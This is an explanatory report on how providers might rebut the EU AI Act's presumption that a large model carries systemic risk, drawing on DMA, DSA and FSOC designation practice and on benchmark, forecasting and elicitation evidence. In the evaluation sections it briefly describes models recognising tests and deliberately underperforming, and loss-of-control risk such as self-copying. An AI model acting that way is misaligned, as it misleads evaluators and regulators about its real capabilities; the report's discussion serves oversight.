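| When duties begin | After the final designation, except in an emergency | When the model meets the condition, even if the Commission has not decided |
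| Whether mitigation counts | Yes, it can end the review before designation | No |

The EU procedure gives companies more access to evidence than FSOC's does, but FSOC's procedure favors the company in nearly every other respect. For example, the EU procedure has no equivalent of FSOC's two-thirds vote requirement, which lets a minority of members block a designation.

This is partly because FSOC reviews a few companies individually over many months, whereas the EU wanted a test that a provider could apply to itself before training. A compute figure makes that possible, but compute is only a rough proxy for capability, and when the proxy is wrong, the provider has to show that it is.

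The EU and FSOC have reason to treat mitigation differently. When an insurer sells a risky business, the danger that the business posed through that insurer shrinks, and the insurer's ordinary supervisor continues to watch what remains. FSOC can give credit for mitigation partly because that supervisor will notice if the company becomes riskier again. A safeguard, by contrast, leaves Heron's underlying capabilities in place. If Heron lost its systemic-risk status, its provider would still have to meet the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models, but it would no longer have to evaluate Heron for systemic risks or report serious incidents under the Act.

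The early start of the duties is harder to justify, because a provider with a strong case has to set up the whole compliance program while it waits for the Commission to decide, however long that takes. A deadline for the decision would fix much of this problem without leaving a dangerous model unsupervised.

### What changed in 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in 2026. At the start of May, the publication page still listed only the version of July 18, 2025. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines once practical experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary.

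The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dealt with problems such as missing technical standards, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 52, so the rules on rebuttal are the same as before.

The bigger change is that the Commission can now fine a provider that fails to notify it or neglects its duties while a rebuttal is pending. Providers and the Commission will probably still settle most disagreements informally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office expects its technical dialogues with providers to continue or intensify, and will use its formal powers when the dialogues fall short. Heron's provider would be sensible to raise its doubts in these dialogues before March, since it has only two weeks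 to file once the plan is settled.

The compute threshold may cause more trouble than the wording of the guidelines. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Many of those models will not be among the most advanced. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the threshold stays where it is, rebuttals, which the Act treats as exceptional, could become routine, and the Commission would have to judge each one under a standard it has barely explained.

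## How the EU has applied the same kind of test to online platforms

Since 2023 the European Commission has applied nearly the same rebuttal standard when deciding which technology companies are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the EU courts have reviewed several of its decisions. Gatekeepers are companies whose services other businesses can hardly avoid using to reach customers. The DMA gives them extra duties meant to keep digital markets fair and open to competitors.

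### The gatekeeper presumption

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three qualitative requirements for a gatekeeper. A company is presumed to meet each requirement once it passes the corresponding numerical threshold.

| Requirement | Threshold for the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service offered in at least three member states |
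| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. Under Article 3(5), it may argue in its notification that it "exceptionally" does not meet the requirements because of the circumstances in which its service operates. The AI Act's rebuttal clause closely follows this wording but refers to the model's "specific characteristics" instead of the service's circumstances.

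The Commission then has 45 working days to decide. It can reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the arguments pass that test, it can open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. It has also accepted some rebuttals without an investigation.

The DMA's duties start six months after the Commission lists a service in a designation decision. A company therefore gets an answer to its arguments before it has to comply, whereas a provider trying to rebut the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk may have to comply while it waits for an answer.

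### What a company may argue

Under a recital of the DMA, part of the explanatory text before the articles, the Commission is to consider only evidence that directly relates to the numerical thresholds, such as how far a service exceeds the user thresholds and for how many years. The recital also excludes economic arguments about market definition or efficiencies from a company's conduct.

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that the Commission had read this recital too narrowly. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court of the European Union held that the recital's examples are not exhaustive and that arguments need not be in figures, as long as they bear directly on one of the presumptions. The court pointed out that the only example for an entrenched position is the number of years above the thresholds, which is essentially the presumption itself. If a company could argue nothing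 else, it could never rebut that presumption.

Meta also argued that counting Messenger, its chat service, separately from Facebook would discourage companies from developing standalone features. The General Court rejected this argument in June 2026 because innovation is not among the criteria for designation, according to the full judgment in kanzlei.biz's *EuG* (2026). An AI provider that cited its model's benefits for medical research would probably fail too, since those benefits would not show that the model poses no systemic risk.

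A company also has to give the Commission its evidence during the designation procedure. The court refused to consider a document Meta submitted about how businesses contact users on Messenger, because Meta had not shown it to the Commission during that procedure.

### Rebuttals the Commission accepted

The Commission has accepted rebuttals more often than the word "exceptionally" suggests. At least ten services that passed the user thresholds have avoided designation. For comparison, seven gatekeepers had a total of 23 designated services in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026).

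In September 2023, the Commission accepted the arguments against designating Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser without opening a market investigation. It did investigate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, and decided in February 2024 not to designate them. It reached the same decision on the social network X in October 2024, also after an investigation. The most recent cases are Apple Ads and Apple Maps, which Apple notified in November 2025. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) records its February 2026 decision not to designate either service.

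Each time, the Commission's reason was broadly that the service had enough users but was not an important gateway for businesses to reach them. Gmail and Outlook.com were among these services even though, as Meta pointed out, both had several million business and end users. The judges replied that Meta had compared only the numbers and ignored the circumstances in which the services operated. Elsewhere in the judgment they mentioned one such circumstance, that people can email users of other providers, whereas Messenger does not let them write freely to users of other services. That may well have helped Gmail and Outlook.com, because a business can reach a Gmail user without using Gmail itself.

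A successful rebuttal may still face a legal challenge. Opera, which makes a competing browser, sued the Commission for not designating Microsoft over Edge, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

### Rebuttals the Commission rejected

TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance accepted that figure but argued that it was still not a gatekeeper.

ByteDance noted that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. The Commission called this irrelevant because ByteDance had passed the alternative threshold, market value. The General Court disagreed, finding that low turnover could count in combination with other evidence but was not enough alone. ByteDance also argued that its value came mainly from China. The Commission replied that a company's worldwide value shows its financial capacity, including its ability to buy innovative competitors.

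ByteDance described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The court upheld the designation. It agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*, but found that TikTok had since strengthened its position even though both competitors had launched similar services.

Meta's arguments for Messenger failed mostly for lack of data. Meta said businesses could reach users elsewhere because 73% of them used more than one messaging service. But that figure covered only Germany in 2021, and Meta had not shown how much time people spent on each service. Messenger also had far more business users than the threshold of 10,000. The exact number is confidential, but the judgment gives it in millions.

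Meta complained that the Commission had accepted similar arguments for iMessage. The judges answered that the Commission must assess each service individually and is not bound by its earlier decisions about other companies. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank critical of the DMA, says the Commission applies its criteria inconsistently. Some of that criticism seems fair, since a company cannot count on an argument that worked for another company. The first accepted rebuttal for an AI model would presumably give other providers only limited guidance too.

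### How strong the evidence has to be

ByteDance argued that raising doubts about the presumption should be enough to get a market investigation. The General Court rejected this argument, relying on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The court held that a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, but that the company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively at this stage.

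ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case in May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used several other platforms, as Foo (2026) reported in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok.

Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed on October 15, 2026 that it dismiss ByteDance's appeal. His opinion is not binding and covers only part of the company's case. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

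According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" test but rephrases it to require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also thinks that once a company meets this standard, the Commission cannot reject its arguments without opening an investigation. In Meta's case, the General Court had instead read the same provision as giving the Commission discretion. If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, companies will have a stronger right to a full examination, though the standard for getting one will stay high.

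Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. In ordinary EU competition law, the authority has to prove an infringement, and companies may bring new evidence to court. The contrast with ByteDance comes largely from the DMA itself. Lawmakers wanted to avoid long case-by-case investigations, and they could not have done so if a few doubts were enough to rebut the DMA's presumption.

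### How Facebook Marketplace lost its status

Under Article 4 of the DMA, the Commission may reconsider a designation at any time, on request or on its own initiative, but only if the facts behind the decision have changed substantially or the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission must also review every gatekeeper at least once every three years, and the gatekeeper's duties continue during the review.

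Facebook Marketplace was the first service to come off the list. The dispute was about whether businesses used it. Meta had no official count of business sellers, so the Commission used "power sellers" as a proxy, defined as users who had posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80% of them in one category. By that measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users a year from 2020 to 2022.

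On July 31, 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited Marketplace users to 20 listings per category each month, and to five in categories such as vehicles, so nobody could qualify as a power seller any more. The Commission still designated Marketplace, partly because a person listing 20 pieces of furniture a month could be running a business.

Meta then took further measures, and on March 5, 2024, two days before it had to start complying, it asked the Commission to end Marketplace's designation. Hirst (2025) reported in *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke* that Meta had eliminated more than 150,000 EU sellers shortly before the request. The Commission agreed on April 23, 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The decision took more than 13 months, and Meta had to comply in the meantime.

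This was an odd result for the DMA, which is partly meant to protect businesses that depend on large platforms. Meta escaped the DMA's duties for Marketplace by removing such businesses from it.

In June 2026, the General Court annulled the original designation of Marketplace as well, while upholding Messenger's. According to *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the Commission had relied on the previous three years' data when it classified the service and failed to analyze the July 2023 limits. It had described the limits as future changes, although Meta had told it that they were already in force. The court found that the Commission had not explained why the limits made no difference, but it did not find that they had driven businesses away.

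The 2025 removal applied only from that date, whereas the annulment applies from the date of the original decision. But the Commission called the ruling's impact "limited" because Marketplace was already off the list, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation* (2026).

### The one-year rule for very large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online, has a simpler rule for ending a designation. It places extra duties, including assessing systemic risks, on platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 33, the Commission must end the designation once a service has stayed below that number for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the company.

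Stripchat, an adult webcam site that the Commission designated in December 2023, lost the status this way in 2025. It qualified because its user numbers had fallen, and it did not have to show that it had become safer. The DSA's ordinary duties still apply to it.

The full-year requirement keeps a platform from moving on and off the list whenever its traffic dips. The rule also gives the Commission little discretion. It must act when the numbers are low enough, whereas under Article 4 of the DMA it "may" act on a company's request.

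### What carries over to AI models

The General Court's standard of proof probably carries over, because the AI guidelines use the same key phrase. The provider of Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, would then need evidence that makes it highly plausible that the model lacks frontier capabilities. A forecast with an obvious weakness would be unlikely to succeed. Under the DMA, if a company's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission can open a five-month investigation. The AI Act has no such stage, so the Commission has to decide on the provider's submissions and whatever else it gathers.

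The Marketplace ruling should help Heron's provider. The judges relied on the general principle that the legality of an EU decision depends on the facts at the time the Commission adopts it. If Heron finished training and did badly on capability tests before the Commission decided, the Commission could hardly rely on the March forecast alone. But the provider should send in those results promptly, because a court might refuse evidence that the Commission never saw.

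A company may also have to respond quickly. The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views on July 26, 2023, and ByteDance replied on August 2. The court found no breach of ByteDance's rights of defense, although the company had also dealt with the Commission earlier in the process.

Another shared problem is deciding what counts as one service or one model. Apple argued that its App Store was several services, one for each kind of device, which could have left the smaller ones below the thresholds. The General Court rejected this argument in July 2026 because all the versions connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). A provider that split a model into specialized versions would probably meet a similar objection, especially since the Commission already treats later modifications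 by the same provider as part of the original model.

The platform thresholds are better evidence than the compute threshold. A service with 45 million users and 10,000 businesses is already well on its way to being a gateway between them, whereas training compute is a more distant proxy for what a model can do. User numbers can also be disputed, although for both Messenger and Marketplace the parties at least agreed that there was something to count. The Commission estimated Messenger's business users from Meta's data for a single week in 2020, and the power-seller proxy for Marketplace stopped working as soon as Meta limited listings.

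The DSA's rules on removing a designation are the least suited to AI models. A platform can lose users, or remove them as Meta did, and the Commission can check the new total against the same threshold. Heron's training compute cannot fall, so an AI version of the DSA's one-year rule would need a different measure. The obvious candidate is the model's capability relative to newer models. But Heron could fall behind newer models without becoming any less dangerous, whereas a platform that loses half its users can at least harm fewer people.

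## What evidence could show that an AI model does not carry systemic risk

A test shows only what a model did when particular people tried particular things, so no test shows that the model is harmless. The provider of Heron, the hypothetical model trained with twice the threshold compute, has to argue from test results to what anyone else could do with the model, and some kinds of evidence support that argument much better than others.

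### Distance from the frontier

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the provider's best evidence is usually that Heron is far less capable than those models. One benchmark cannot establish this, because a model can be weak at mathematics and excellent at programming. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, combine several benchmarks into one score. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models, to the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks. To score a new model, they multiply its result on each benchmark, written as a fraction, by the weight in the table, then add the four products and subtract 5.25.

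| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model that the regulator picks. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now far behind the frontier, so the regulator would need a much stronger reference today.

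Suppose Heron gets 68%, 42%, 58% and 88% on the four benchmarks. Its score is 0.97, just under the line. But GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, and two more correct answers would put Heron over the line. If those questions are a sample of all possible hard science questions, a result of 42% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An error of that size would move the combined score by about 0.11, five times Heron's margin, so a gap this small does not count as evidence.

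Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. This hurts an honest provider, because a weaker model then looks closer to the frontier than it is. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval was already saturated in May 2025, and they recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

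Epoch's index deals with benchmark saturation by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on more than one, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that its method for detecting sudden accelerations in capability produced many false positives on synthetic data. The index is probably more useful to a regulator for ranking models than for detecting a sudden jump in frontier capabilities.

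A model with a low average score can still be strong in one area. Vanschoren (2025) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model below the frontier on general tests may still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. A low combined score is therefore good evidence on the legal question of whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but weaker evidence that it is safe.

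### Forecasts made before training

When Heron's provider notifies the Commission in March, it can offer only a forecast. Developers can predict a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts the next word of a text) quite well from training compute, but they have more trouble predicting test scores.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined data from earlier scaling studies and found that scores on most tasks followed no predictable curve. Some scores jumped suddenly, some fell as models grew and others showed no trend. A curve that fit the scores in one experimental setup did not reliably fit them in another. In contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rose predictably with the training budget.

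These findings conflict less than they seem to. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple curve under controlled conditions, but tuning after the main training run can shift it a lot without changing that run's compute. Models with similar compute therefore vary widely in accuracy. Heron's provider might predict the raw model's accuracy well and still be wrong about the finished product's.

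The size of the forecasting error matters too. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested forecasts on 66 tasks. Standard curves were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, and a neural network trained to make the forecasts was off by 1.99. If the provider forecasts that Heron will finish three points behind the best models, an ordinary error could erase that gap, but even a bad error probably would not erase a forecast gap of 30 points.

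The provider can make its forecast more credible by testing it. If it trains small models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, it can predict the third model's scores from the first two models' scores before measuring them, then report the error. An error of six points over a tenfold increase in compute would be a bad sign for a forecast that has to cover another twentyfold increase. The test requires several models built the same way, which a provider trying a new design may not have. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most existing methods have this limitation or a similar one.

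### Tests in the four risk areas

General benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists four risks that every company signing it must assess. The table sets out what Heron's provider would have to show for each risk and why that is difficult.

| Risk area in the Code | What the provider would have to show | Main difficulty |
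|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Heron does not make an attack much easier or more damaging | Testers cannot build the weapon, so they use substitutes |
| Loss of control | Heron cannot escape human direction, for instance by copying or improving itself | The ability may appear only when the model has tools and time |
| Cyber offence | Heron does not enable large, sophisticated attacks | Results depend heavily on the tools and time that testers allow |
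| Harmful manipulation | Heron cannot distort beliefs or behavior on a large scale | Effects may build up over many conversations |

The cheapest tests are sets of questions, which measure what the model knows. Task-based tests measure whether it can use that knowledge. Human uplift studies compare how well one group of people does a task with the model and another group does it without. These studies come closest to what the regulator wants to know, but they tend to be small because recruiting people is slow and expensive.

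Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly well developed but thinks manipulation testing is in its early stages. He also cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many cover only a narrow point and many consist of AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

A single successful attempt can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but failed attempts do not prove that it lacks one, because other testers might still find it. Even if tests found no dangerous abilities in any of the four areas, the provider's case would be incomplete, since the Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

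### Why a low score may understate ability

A tester who asks a question once, in plain words, may get a much worse answer than a determined user would. "Elicitation" means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving the prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation per answer or training the model further on the task. The Code requires signatories to do this at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse the model would. Signatories must also test the model with the tools they expect customers to give it.

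Allowing a model several attempts at a task can by itself change a test result, and someone trying to make a weapon would try again after a bad answer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices against the Code, records tests on weapons-related tasks that allowed five attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 41%.

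Refusals cause a different error, because a model that has learned to decline questions about viruses will score close to zero on a virology test even if it knows the answers. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, so such a score would give Heron's provider almost no support. The Code asks signatories to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

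The amount of elicitation needed depends on the claim. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not ask for the best possible tools in their benchmark comparison because they only want to rank models. A command line, a way to run Python and a file editor are enough if every model gets them. To show that Heron cannot carry out a cyberattack, the provider would need to try much harder to elicit its capabilities, since an attacker may have better tools than those in a standard test.

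A model can also become more capable after it is tested. A provider can connect Heron to a search engine, let it run for hours instead of minutes or fine-tune it, all without adding much to the training compute. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model by decision. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that underestimated the model's abilities. It does not give a number for this margin, so a provider can make it quite small.

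Providers normally want high benchmark scores, but a provider contesting systemic-risk status wants low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that it might weaken its model on the chosen benchmarks or make little effort to elicit the model's abilities. They expect concern for reputation to discourage this, since a low score makes a product look bad. That seems optimistic when the scores are in a confidential filing, especially if the provider advertises better results from a different setup. Their stronger remedy is to use the regulator's result if the regulator gets much better performance from the model with the provider's stated methods.

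Test results can also be misleading because some models recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, and a model may perform below its ability. The Code requires signatories to minimize this risk, but nobody has a fully reliable way to rule it out. A low score deserves less weight when the model shows signs that it recognized the test.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers ask the model Heron to carry out a dangerous task 300 times and it never succeeds. How high could its true success rate plausibly be?

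If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation works well when n is at least 30 or so.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
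|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Three hundred clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. At 1%, a million attempts at the same task with Heron would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers. The true rate may be zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that. A model that fails once in every 200 attempts would still pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time.

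Real trials are rarely independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword them, and a model that fails at one version will probably fail at the others. If the 300 trials are ten scenarios in 30 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the testers effectively have ten trials and the upper limit is about 26%. Usually the wording makes some difference, and the limit falls somewhere between 1% and 26%. Testers can't tell where from the results, because when every trial has the same result, there is no variation from which to estimate how closely the trials are related.

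Test requests are seldom representative of what an attacker would send. The 3/n rule concerns only the average failure rate over the kind of requests that the testers sampled. If one unusual phrasing works every time but the testers never tried it, the rule cannot reveal the weakness, however many trials they run. Varied scenarios and experts acting as attackers are therefore often more useful than another thousand automated prompts.

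### Reach

Under Annex XIII, the Commission must also consider how many people use a model. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is a further criterion.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that wide use creates dangers of its own. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm to one person, but it may shift public opinion if millions of people use it, even if the model isn't especially capable. They also think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

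A provider can use low user numbers to address a concern about bias, but not one about weapons, because a single user may be enough to cause harm. Low numbers help a provider's case less than high numbers hurt it, especially since limited distribution is already a weak ground for rebuttal.

A provider may not know how many people use its model. Suppose 200 businesses connect to Heron through an API, an interface for other software, and each builds an app with 50,000 users. Ten million people then use Heron, but its provider sees only 200 accounts. Röttger and colleagues would require monthly user counts from every company that gives enough people access to a model, however small the company is and even if someone else developed the model, so that regulators could add up the figures for each model. The researchers reject download counts, web searches and surveys as substitutes, partly because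 most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

### Outside evaluators and safety cases

A provider that designs, runs and reports its own tests has many chances to bias the results in its favor, even without lying. The Code requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators as well, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" or the provider has searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or managerially. Signatories must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether a low score came from inability, a refusal or broken software.

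Independent evaluators have no incentive to find nothing, but their independence does not make up for poor access. An outside team with two weeks and a model that refuses half its questions will probably learn less than a diligent internal team. There may also be no model to test at the time of notification, though outsiders could still check the forecast by examining the smaller models and repeating the calculations.

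A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks each claim into smaller ones until each has evidence behind it. Engineers have long used safety cases for hazardous facilities such as nuclear plants. The Code's rules on model reports call for something similar, though they do not use the term: a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

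A rebuttal needs a different main claim. In a model report, the provider may argue that Heron's risks are acceptable because its filters work, but in a rebuttal it has to argue that Heron lacks the capabilities in the first place. That argument might depend on three claims:

- Heron scores well below the best models, by more than the measurement error;
- the testers drew out nearly everything Heron can do;
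- foreseeable tools and fine-tuning would not close the gap.

Setting the argument out this way lets the regulator see where it is weakest. If each of the three claims is 90% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%. This is easy to miss in a long report that presents plenty of evidence for the first claim and very little for the other two. The list of conditions that would undo the argument is also useful, because the provider can see in advance what would require a new notification.

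### The Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The Code already has one standard for treating a model more lightly. The signatory compares the model with a "safe reference model" instead of proving its safety from scratch. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model can pass for cyberattacks but fail for biological weapons.

A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

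- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report;
- the signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if:

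- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

The signatory must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

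*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company releasing three sizes of one model, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that the biggest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, the talk suggests that the smaller one can benefit from the clause. The company then does not need outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give outside researchers free access after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may also not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. The smaller model still has systemic-risk status, and most of the duties still apply.

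The benchmark condition is stricter than it looks. If two equally capable models are tested on ten benchmarks with independent errors, the new one will score no higher than the other on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. In practice, much therefore depends on what counts as a "negligible" margin. The condition for older reference models is looser, since a model from before July 2025 can qualify without a full risk assessment.

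This standard would need one big change before the Commission could use it for rebuttals. A reference model might be acceptable only because of its safeguards, and the comparison takes safeguards into account. Heron's provider would instead have to compare the two models without safeguards, using a reference model that the Commission already accepts as lacking high-impact capabilities. Providers would then at least know how low a score has to be.

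### Weighing the duties against their cost

Even good evidence leaves some chance that Heron is dangerous. A simple rule for deciding whether that chance is small enough is to keep the status when the harm that the duties would be expected to prevent exceeds their cost:

p × r × H > C

Here p is the probability, given the evidence, that Heron poses a systemic risk. H is the expected yearly harm if Heron poses that risk and its provider is under none of the duties. r is the share of that harm the duties would prevent, and C is the yearly cost of the duties, including the regulator's time.

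The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a dangerous Heron would have a 1% chance each year of causing €200 billion of damage, so H, the expected annual damage, is €2 billion. If the duties would prevent a quarter of that expected damage, they are worth €500 million a year when Heron is dangerous. If they cost €10 million a year, the status is worth keeping whenever p, the probability that Heron is dangerous, is above 2%.

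Suppose officials initially put the chance that Heron is dangerous at 10%. The provider's tests would expose 80% of dangerous models, and harmless models always pass. If Heron passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.2%, and it should keep its systemic-risk status. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 90%, a pass would lower that chance to 1.1%, and the status should end. A provider with a harmless model therefore benefits from tougher tests, provided that the regulator can see how tough they were.

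The rule depends on accurate inputs, but nobody knows H to within a factor of ten. If H were €200 million, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 20%, and Heron would have been exempt from the duties before anyone tested it. The formula is mostly useful for identifying what people disagree about. For example, two officials who both trust the tests may still want different outcomes because one of them expects the duties to prevent very little harm.

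### How the burden of proof changes the answer

Now suppose that experts examine the same tests and give estimates of p between 0.5% and 8%. The break-even point is still 2%.

Credible estimates of p fall on both sides of 2%, so whichever side has the burden of proof will fail to meet it. Heron keeps the status if the provider must show that p is below 2%, and loses it if the regulator must show that p is above 2%. The burden matters less when the evidence is strong, but for AI models it rarely is. The EU places the burden on the provider and expects its arguments to raise obvious doubt, so Heron would probably keep its status in a case like this.

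There is a good case for such a demanding standard. The provider has the model, the training data and the staff who know its weaknesses, so it can produce evidence more easily than the Commission can. Weak elicitation, refusals, later improvements and deliberate underperformance also all lead test scores to understate what the model can do. A regulator that took low scores at face value would therefore mostly err by clearing models that do carry systemic risk. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

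One argument for leniency is that the rules may cover more models than their drafters expected. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and they warned that the compute threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. Duties designed for a few frontier companies may be far too heavy for a company that is the fortieth to cross the threshold. Vanschoren makes a similar point about smaller firms, though he also warns that too narrow a label would leave serious dangers unaddressed. The AI Office also has limited staff, so supervising weaker models leaves it less time for stronger ones.

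A standard can also be so demanding that no provider could meet it, which would make the right to rebut the presumption unusable in practice. If the Commission wanted proof that Heron fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, the provider would need 30,000 independent trials without a failure for each kind of misuse, and even those would not cover a phrasing that no tester had thought of.

It makes more sense for the amount of evidence required to depend on how far the model is from the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a similar scheme, with percentages they call illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, one that reaches that mark takes two more cheap benchmarks, and only models that those benchmarks don't rule out take the expensive ones. The cut-offs would have to rise with the frontier, and every model should get a quick check for dangerous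 specialties such as virology before it is excused from further tests. The provider of a model far behind on everything could then rebut the presumption for a few thousand euros. Heron, at 0.97 against a threshold of 0.99, would have to take the full set of tests, and its provider should expect the rebuttal to fail unless the tests showed a much wider gap.

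## Annual reevaluation of designated US financial companies

Section 113(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to reevaluate each designated US financial company at least once a year, and to rescind the designation if the company no longer meets the legal standard. The review is automatic, but release is much harder to obtain because ending a designation takes as many votes as making one.

### The steps of a review

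The Code of Federal Regulations' *Council reevaluation and rescission of determinations* (2012) requires the Council to notify the company in writing before each review and give it at least 30 days to send material contesting the designation. Council members cannot delegate the vote on whether to rescind a designation.

The rest of the procedure comes from the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which was still in force in August 2026. A review now runs roughly as follows:

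1. The Council notifies the company, and the company sends its written arguments.
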